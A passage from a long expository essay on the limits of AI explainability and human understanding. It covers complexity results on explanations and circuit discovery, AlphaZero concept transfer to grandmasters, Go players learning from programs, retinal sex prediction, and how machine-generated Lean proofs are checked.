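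Competitors in markets and wars try to do roughly this to each other, and Hibbard studied it as a game between a predictor and an "evader". He proved that whichever side has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents can always win eventually. In his experiments with much simpler programs, the winner of each round gained memory and the loser lost some, and over a broad range of settings one side ended up with all the memory. The exception is a player that chooses truly at random, which wins half the rounds against any opponent.

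A person can quickly learn how Legg's slow predictor works and why it succeeds. But if it ran long enough to settle on a program that matches the data, that program might be unreadable. Understanding how the predictor searches would not help a person understand the program it found.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Computer scientists have also studied how much work it takes to find an explanation. Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant either has a good income and no debts, or has a guarantor. An applicant with all three gets a loan. One explanation is that they have a guarantor, which is enough whatever their income and debts. Another is that they have a good income and no debts. Both are *sufficient reasons*, sets of facts about the input that guarantee the output, but the first is smaller because it contains one fact instead of two.

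A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the program's answer. Three facts form only eight possible sets, but 100 facts form more than 10³⁰. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions (recounted in Bassan, Huang and Katz, *Unifying Formal Explanations*, 2026). The task is therefore at least as hard as a large family of problems for which every known method's running time explodes on the worst cases as they get bigger. Most computer scientists think no method avoids this. For neural networks, the problem belongs to a class that they believe is harder still.

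People usually regard decision trees as easy to understand, so this result is a reason not to equate being hard to explain optimally with being opaque. Anyone can follow a decision tree from the top to the answer, but they may be unable to find the shortest possible justification for that answer.

Bassan and colleagues also found that explaining a program's decisions in general can be easier than explaining one decision. Suppose a bank approves everyone except self-employed applicants without a guarantor. Half of all applicants are self-employed, and half of each group have a guarantor. One self-employed applicant has a guarantor and is approved. Three quarters of all applicants are approved, but only half of the self-employed are, so learning that this applicant is self-employed makes the approval less certain. Because a true fact can have this effect, it is hard to find a good explanation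 by adding or removing facts one at a time.

The problem disappears when we average over all applicants. The bank treats two randomly picked applicants alike 62.5 per cent of the time. If both are self-employed or both are not, this rises to 75 per cent on average. Knowing more can never lower this average. Bassan and colleagues used this to prove that a program can quickly find a set of facts that is sufficient on average, to a chosen degree, and that would no longer be sufficient if any fact were dropped. This works even for neural networks, provided the average is over a fixed set of data. The corresponding problem for a single decision remains NP-hard.

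These explanations treat the network as a black box. Others refer to its internal units, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard such explanations are to find. One task is to find a small set of units, called a circuit, that gives the network's answer to a particular input when all the other units are switched off. The paper proves that this is NP-hard, and that finding a circuit that works for every input is probably harder. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

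Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem that is still useful, which is to find a working circuit and at least one unit it cannot do without. Researchers can solve it by switching off units one at a time until the answer changes. The last unit switched off is essential to the circuit that remained just before that step. Other units in that circuit may be superfluous, but researchers know at least one place to intervene. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automatic methods actually solve this easier problem, which could explain why some circuits match a network in tests but fail on other inputs.

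These proofs concern the worst case. They show that no fast method can work on every network, if the usual assumptions about hard problems are right, but trained networks might have structures that make them easier to interpret. Adolfi and colleagues say the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise, though they insist that their results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks. Nanda and colleagues decoded most of the adding network, and their explanation would be just as good even if a shorter one existed.

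### Length against accuracy

Even an explanation that is easy to find could be too long to read, and a shorter one might leave things out. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation whose Kolmogorov complexity is significantly lower than the model's must disagree with the model on at least one input. This is close to true by definition, because an explanation that agreed everywhere would be a description of the model's behaviour shorter than the shortest possible one. The theorem does not show that the disagreement matters, since a short explanation could be wrong about one input in a trillion or about half of all inputs.

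Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They argue that four things cannot go together, namely a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that somebody could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as they liked. They do not try to define "interpretable", and instead assume that an interpretable explanation must at least be short, because people can read and remember only so much. Leaving out some small terms, their result is:

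```
length of explanation + average surprise
    ≥ average complexity of the right output, given the input
```

Surprise measures how low a probability the model gave the right output. If the probability was 1 in 1,024, the surprise is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The inequality holds because a faithful explanation lets people calculate the model's probabilities and use them to give likely outputs short codes. The explanation and the right output's code together describe that output completely, so their combined length can't be less than the length of its shortest description.

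Suppose that describing the right output takes 10,000 bits on average, and the model's average surprise is 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 8,000 bits, which is 1,000 characters, or about a third of a page. The bound can never be much greater than the length of a typical output, because an output can always be described by writing it out in full. For a chatbot that gives one-page answers, the bound is therefore not much more than a page, which people can certainly read. A complete account of a chatbot would surely be far longer, but this inequality doesn't prove that.

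Suzuki and Wang recommend that people give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They also recommend that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete. This advice is sensible even if their bound is weak, because complete faithfulness is an extreme standard that people rarely meet when they explain anything else.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) is about proving that a network has at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy and takes no understanding of the network, but it requires a lot of computation. Someone who knows how the network works may be able to deal with thousands of inputs in one step, but with a less exact guarantee. The paper tested such strategies on 151 small transformers. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less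 accuracy, and proofs that relied on less understanding of the network tended to be longer.

The trade-off between accuracy and brevity is therefore not fixed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a good explanation as one that makes better combinations of the two possible. The circles in the adding network are an example, since five cosines replaced thousands of separate answers with little loss of accuracy.

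### Are some truths closed to human minds?

None of these results is specifically about people. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that human minds have limits of their own. In his terms, a mind is "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. A rat can learn many mazes, but presumably no amount of training would teach it one whose correct turns follow the prime numbers. McGinn saw no reason to think humans are the first animals without such limits.

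McGinn's main example was consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain, and they know the brain through their senses, which reveal only an object in space. He argued that no concept people could form from either source would explain how the brain produces experience. He thought a non-magical explanation existed but that people couldn't understand it. If he is right, a machine that forms concepts differently might understand things that people can't.

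The physicist David Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument is that a simple computer can do whatever a better one can, given enough time and memory, and that people can extend their own memory and speed with paper and machines. Deutsch thinks any remaining advantage of an alien or artificial mind would have to be something that no explanation could convey, and he regards belief in such things as little better than belief in the supernatural.

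This argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. With enough paper, a person could do every multiplication in a language model by hand. They would understand it in the lowest grade, by having followed each step, but might have no idea what the model was doing. Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding, since he thinks people understand things by inventing and criticising explanations. But on that view, the universality of computers does not show that people can invent or grasp every explanation.

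McGinn's comparison with rats has a similar weakness. Rats don't have language or mathematics and, as far as anybody knows, have never thought about prime numbers. People can state problems they fail to solve, and they have repeatedly learned concepts that nobody could picture, such as curved four-dimensional space. A limit on what minds without language can learn may therefore not be a good guide to the limits of minds with language.

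The theorems do not settle this dispute. If human thinking is a kind of computation, Rice's and Chaitin's theorems apply to people and machines equally, so they give machines no advantage. If it is not, the theorems don't apply to it. The results on the resources an explanation requires also apply to every computer, and Deutsch can answer most worries about length by allowing more time.

Legg's theorem comes closest to supporting McGinn, because it implies that a sufficiently complex machine can learn to predict sequences that a given person cannot. But Deutsch would point out that a person with a notebook or a computer is part of a more complex predictor. A person can also understand the rule behind a sequence and still fail to predict it. For example, someone could write a sequence of 0s and 1s by recording the opposite of each guess a woman makes, and tell her the rule. She would understand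 it completely but still guess every digit wrong.

So settling the dispute requires evidence about people. If people still didn't understand some network after ten years, that would be weak evidence for McGinn, since they might succeed in the eleventh. Each success supports Deutsch a little, but his claim covers "anything that can be explained", which nobody can test one example at a time, and people tend to publish the cases they managed to understand.

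Testing how understanding changes as explanations get harder would be more informative. Researchers could give people explanations of programs with more and more interacting parts, let them use notes, diagrams and software for as long as they like, then ask them to predict what a change to each program would do. If harder explanations only took longer to learn, that would favour Deutsch. If people stopped improving at some point, however much time and help they had, while another program could still predict correctly from the same explanation, that would favour McGinn.

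## Can people learn what a machine has learned?

Researchers have run smaller versions of this test by giving people something a computer worked out and measuring how much of it they could learn. An early attempt used a chess ending with only five pieces on the board.

### Two bishops against a knight

In this ending, White has a king and two bishops, and Black has a king and a knight. Chess players had long believed that Black could usually draw with careful defence. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work out the result of every possible position, and found that White generally wins.

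Thompson's program did not learn from experience. Such programs work backwards from positions whose result is already known:

1. Mark every position in which White has checkmated Black or has safely won the knight.
2. Mark every position in which White can move to a marked position.
3. Mark every position in which all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark.

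White can force a win from any marked position, and the number of repetitions shows how long the win takes. The finished table contains a best move for every position but no explanations. Some of its wins take more than 50 moves and may fail in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

John Roycroft studied the ending with Thompson's table, and researchers later tested how well he had learned it. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) call him the world's foremost endgame scholar and report that he was "unable to master the entire domain" but had achieved at least partial mastery. He was only one person, but few people were better qualified. The table gave him the right move for any position he looked up, but he still had to find ideas that would let him play without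 it.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to king and two bishops against king and queen, which they expected to be even harder for people. This endgame has about a hundred million positions, so someone who looked at one per second without stopping would need over three years to see them all. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had put the others off, but those grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying.

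*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) recounts a general explanation for such difficulties from Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. Using a table takes almost no calculation but an enormous amount of memory, while searching ahead from the rules takes little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. People are bad at memorizing and calculating on that scale, so they need a program that balances the two. Michie called the range of suitable programs the "human window". Bouton's method for Nim falls easily within it, because a player needs only to remember one rule and do some small sums. Roycroft never found anything comparable for the whole of the two-bishops ending.

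### Judging a program by what its pupils learn

In 1988 Michie proposed judging learning programs partly by what they can teach people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains his three standards. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, who must then do better than people who studied the same data on their own. *Learning to Play* (2026) judges that AlphaGo met only the weak standard.

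In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues devised an experiment to test for the ultra-strong standard. They defined a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it on new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away, according to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020). Like opacity, comprehensibility in this sense always depends on which group of people is studying the program.

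Their programs came from inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Given some family trees, such a system might produce this definition of a grandparent:

```
p(X, Y) if X is the mother of Y
p(X, Y) if X is the father of Y
grandparent(X, Y) if p(X, Z) and p(Z, Y)
```

The system invented p to shorten the definition. Without p, it would need a separate rule for each of the four combinations of mothers and fathers. For great-great-grandparents it would need 16 rules, while a definition using p would still take only three lines. But a reader has to notice that p means "parent". Muggleton and colleagues found that people's understanding depended both on how complex a program was and on whether it contained unexplained names like p.

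Researchers then tested whether a program could teach people something they had failed to learn by themselves. The participants could not reliably work out a concept about relationships from examples alone, but they could apply the rule that the program had learned to new cases once they were given it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The result shows that people can sometimes use an idea they could not discover, so they may be able to learn many things from machines that they would never have found themselves.

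However, someone who has memorised a rule without knowing why it works can also pass this test. Skemp's boy with the decimal-point rule would have passed if the new cases had all been multiplications.

A correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai and colleagues taught people simple two-player games using rules that a program had learned. People did significantly better than those who learned alone when the rules fell within what the researchers call a cognitive window, a set of limits on how complex a rule can be, and significantly worse when the rules fell outside it. Perhaps those who did worse gave up a rough strategy that worked for a better one that they couldn't carry out.

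Breaking an idea into parts and teaching the simple ones first may help, since a learner who already knows what a parent is can learn "grandparent" from a one-line definition. Translating rules into ordinary English has so far been less successful. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing which examples to learn from.

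### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Inductive logic programming produces rules that people can at least read. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, stores what it learned only in its weights. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still accurately calculate many human chess concepts from the network's activity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have.

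They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a weaker version of the program chose different moves. Such a position probably involves something AlphaZero learned late in training. They then compared the continuation AlphaZero's search chose with continuations it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated the chosen continuation from the rejected ones.

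Suppose a network has three units, whose values are (3, 1, 2) in the chosen continuation and (1, 1, 4) in a rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen continuation a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, so it separates them. AlphaZero's layer had 16,384 units, and the direction had to separate the continuations at every step. The method favoured directions that were mostly zeros, on the assumption that these were more likely to represent a single idea. Other positions in which the same direction separated good play from bad could then serve as puzzles about that idea.

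Most of these directions were not useful for teaching. Some represented familiar concepts, and others worked in only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching them to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that matched the finished program on fewer than a fifth of a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. They also trained earlier versions on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that the concept's puzzles helped more. Selecting for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

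A further test was meant to ensure that the concepts were new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original directions. But a concept could pass this test because positions that involve it rarely arise in human games, even if grandmasters would recognise the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, and that any description of a new concept in words will resemble old ones.

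They tested the surviving concepts on four elite players. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. Michie and Hayes-Michie had observed that human experts also teach mainly through well-chosen examples, because they cannot put much of their skill into words.

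The results do not identify the players, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any whole-puzzle gains and losses that match these counts and this average give a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error implies.

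The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, although they made this comparison with the networks. After seeing a dozen strange answers, a player might simply start looking for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility, but reply that grandmasters routinely look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

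The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the protection of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six, and still have the better position, but the sacrifice loses if the pawn isn't on h6.

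After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained how White could also use the pawn on h6 as a target for an attack. Explaining what the pawn changed takes more than remembering the move. On new puzzles about the same concept, the player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this theme, but in a later one rejected the right move because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that players learn principles, such as getting the king to safety early, that make some ideas seem irrelevant before the players have considered them. AlphaZero learned without teachers, so it had nobody to give it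 such habits.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample, because professionals have studied with strong programs since shortly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. Players made significantly better moves after programs overtook them. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves improved too.

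It is harder to tell whether the players understood more or had only memorised the program's usual moves. Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 moves by professionals and found that the improvement was largest early in the game. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because similar openings come up often. But judgement also matters most in the opening, where calculation helps least, so better judgement could produce it too.

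Moves where players differ from the program are more informative. In an essay about the work of Shin and colleagues, the writer Henrik Karlsson reports that about 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program, and the other 60 per cent from moves that the program would not have chosen. That is some evidence of understanding, though a player could also have memorised a program's second choice.

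One Go player learned a machine's idea well enough to use it in new positions. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found a way to win by building a large ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had used this plan to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play. He could remember the plan and recognise when it was working, but he could not have memorised the games in advance because his opponent's replies varied.

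### A patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists could not do this and had no particular reason to think it was possible. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the network trained on about 1.8 million images and achieved an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.97. This means that, given random photographs of one man and one woman, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

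Such a network might exploit a coincidence in the data, such as clinics with one type of camera treating mostly women. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Others soon got similar but weaker results. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93, but their network classified only 78.6 per cent of photographs from an outside source correctly. It did worse when the fovea, the area of sharpest vision, was diseased. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs from a varied group of patients. The photographs evidently contained information about sex, though a network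 could not always use it as well as the first report suggested.

Some of the differences between men's and women's retinal photographs turned out to be visible. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) recounts earlier measurements in young adults. Women's photographs had stronger green and blue colouring, a more oval optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), and one main artery that ran closer to the fovea. An ordinary statistical formula combining such measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779, far better than chance but well below the networks.

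In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to suggest what to measure. They trained it to recognise a patient's sex from photographs of the eye, looked at images that highlighted the areas affecting its answer, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Nine of these held up when they measured a separate set of photographs, and five held up again in another set. For example, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc.

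The researchers checked every hypothesis against eyes rather than against the network, so misleading highlighted images would have done little harm. They then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. After training, the ophthalmologists' performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

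The research on retinal sex differences established some facts about eyes that doctors can now use without any network, but it did not show that the network relied on those facts or that they account for most of its success. The claim that the research "opens the black box of AI", quoted in an account by the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), therefore goes too far. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the 97 per cent figure as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements.

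### What makes knowledge teachable

Five visible features are few enough to remember, and doctors already knew how to look at vessels and the optic disc. Pelrine's plan was also easy to explain to someone who knew Go. But a program can be accurate because it combines far more evidence than a person can handle.

If 1,000 independent details of a retinal photograph each indicated the patient's sex correctly 53 per cent of the time, a program that went with the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time. A doctor who learned five of these details and did the same would be right about 56 per cent of the time. Anyone could read the program's list and understand why voting works, but people could not do what it does by eye, and training them would hardly help. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the retinal networks work this way, but if they do, that would explain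 why the features people have found are less accurate than the networks.

Knowledge can also be hard to teach because it is full of exceptions. In many chess endings, moving one piece by one square turns a win into a draw. A short rule will then be wrong in many positions, and every exception gives the learner more to remember. If only some stretches of the two-bishops ending follow patterns, we would expect partial mastery like Roycroft's. Better concepts might reduce the number of exceptions, as p reduces the number of rules in the family tree.

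What people can learn from a machine also depends on what they already know. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because grandmasters knew enough chess to generalise from a handful of positions. A beginner who studied the same puzzles would see a bishop move to g5 and back to e3, and might conclude that the program had wasted a move.

The studies of chess and eyes also had a reliable answer for each puzzle or photograph, so pupils could find out when they were wrong. And researchers chose what to teach. Schut and colleagues removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts before any grandmaster saw them. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept, and a human player might find some of the rejected ones easy. The remaining 2.4 per cent is therefore not a measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

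## How can a proof that nobody can read be checked?

Players who don't understand a chess program's move can still play it and see whether they win. A theorem about every possible map can't be tested this way, because nobody can try every map. Mathematicians normally believe a theorem because they have followed its proof or trust somebody who has. If no one can follow the proof, they need another reason to believe the theorem.

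### Tymoczko's objection

Mathematicians first faced this problem on a large scale in 1976, when Appel and Haken announced their computer-assisted proof of the Four Color Theorem. In 1979, Tymoczko objected that the proof made mathematics partly experimental. His objection depended on his view that a proof normally convinces mathematicians, that they can survey it (go through it from beginning to end), and that they could in principle write it out in formal logic. He argued that nobody could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof.

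Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later he justifies some results by saying that he has checked them himself and that the argument is too long to write down. The Martians get used to this, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" was the same kind of step. People have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon, but it comes from engineering and experience, not from mathematics.

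Several philosophers replied besides Burge, who thought that Appel and Haken were using the machine to do their own reasoning. Paul Teller (1980) argued that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one, so a proof too long for us to survey is still a proof. Detlefsen and Luker (1980) pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, which they also trusted partly from experience. If that makes the Four Color Theorem experimental, then much of older mathematics is experimental too.

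Proofs that people can read have also turned out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the Four Color Theorem in 1879, and nobody found the gap in it for 11 years. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw, which Wiles took another year to repair, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*.

In Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, the part meant to be checked by hand may have been weaker than the part done by computer. In the 1990s Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to check the proof and gave up. They reported that the manual part was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of it. They wrote a simpler proof, which needed only 633 cases but still used a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that a proof assistant called Coq could check from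 start to finish.

Tymoczko was right that belief in the theorem depended on trusting a machine, but trusting a human reader is not obviously safer. His objection is more convincing as a complaint about understanding. People who have read through a good proof usually know why the theorem is true, but they can't learn that from being told that 1,834 cases all came out right.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

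Later proofs involved far more than 1,834 cases. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

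The positive half of this result is easy to check, because a short program can go through all the triples in the published colouring of the first 7,824 numbers. The proof of the negative half had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, and 2⁷⁸²⁵ has 2,356 digits.

Their program ruled out huge groups of colourings at once by following the consequences of a few choices. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. If 12 is blue as well, 13 has to be red. Eventually some number has no colour left. For example, 7,825 forms a triple with 5,180 and 5,865, and another with 625 and 7,800, so it can be neither colour if the first pair is red and the second is blue.

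The calculation took about two days on 800 processors, and the full record of its steps filled about 200 terabytes. Somebody reading 1,000 characters a minute without stopping would need about 380,000 years to read it. A separate, much simpler program checked the record. It only had to check whether each step followed from what came before, not work out why the first program had chosen it. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later repeated the check with a program they had proved correct in Coq.

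There is little reason to doubt the result, but nobody would learn much from reading the record, because it contains no explanation of why the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 rather than at, say, 9,000.

### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants do this kind of checking for mathematics in general. About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls this definition and adds that he knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article written that way. Such an article would be unbearable to write and to read. Tedium is no obstacle for a computer, so a proof assistant can require a similar standard.

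The proof assistant in most of the recent cases is Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove programs correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A user first writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's language, then writes the proof as code. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a complete example, which looks like this with simpler names:

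```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨x, y⟩ => ⟨y, x⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for any propositions A and B, if "A and B" is true then "B and A" is true. The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of an "if ... then" statement is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. The function here takes the pair (x, y) and returns (y, x).

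Lean expands this shorthand into a longer form and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the program that does the checking. The kernel works out what each piece proves. Since y proves B and x proves A, the pair ⟨y, x⟩ proves "B and A", which is what the statement requires, so the kernel accepts it. If the second line ended in ⟨x, y⟩, a proof of A would be where a proof of B belongs, and Lean would reject it. The kernel does this without any information about what A and B mean.

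For harder theorems, people use *tactics*, which are programs that search for a proof. One tactic, `grind`, can find the proof above by itself. It doesn't matter how a tactic finds a proof, because the kernel checks the result. Lecture notes from MIT make the same point about language models. The search can be as complicated and unreliable as you like, as long as the checker is small and independent of it.

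Every proof also depends on axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick something from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets people treat equivalent objects as one, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. People can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will continue with a warning. The official guide to validating a proof in Lean therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A `sorry` anywhere in the argument appears in that list as an extra axiom.

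The kernel is a program and may have bugs, so other people have written independent ones, including nanoda and lean4lean. A tool called Comparator combines these protections to check proofs from untrusted people or programs. According to Lean's instructions, the person who wants to be convinced writes the theorem in one file with `sorry` as its proof, and the other party supplies a second file with a real proof. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox, where the file's code cannot tamper with the rest of the computer. It then checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through one or more kernels.

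People can use such a system to verify an argument they do not fully understand. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one of his theorems and still had "small lingering doubts". In 2020 he challenged others to formalise it, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections. In *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington, De Moura (2026) says the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

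### Buzzard's four questions

Scholze's proof was a human argument that people had already studied closely. AI systems now produce both new proofs and the Lean code for them, so the claim that "Lean has checked it" has to carry more weight. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, proposed four questions to ask first, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

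1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives two lines that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, they are:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is at least 3 then xᵏ + yᵏ is not zᵏ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement, so this mistake is less dangerous than one that makes a theorem easier to prove. If somebody wrote that k must be at least 3 and also less than 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no such k exists.

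An expert can spot the mistake in two lines of definitions, but some statements depend on thousands. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, the standard library that human experts check. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

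He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The argument has some merit, though it sounds circular. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the classification would be false and no valid proof of it could exist. The argument gives less protection against a mistake in the definition of a simple group, which could make the theorem cover too few groups.

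Compiling the code can also be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of Lean. He put it in a sandbox because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he refused to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

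A repository can compile without proving the theorem on its front page. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells people to check that the build includes the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Comparator automates much of this checking, but it cannot check whether the trusted statement means what its author intended.

### False theorems that Lean accepted

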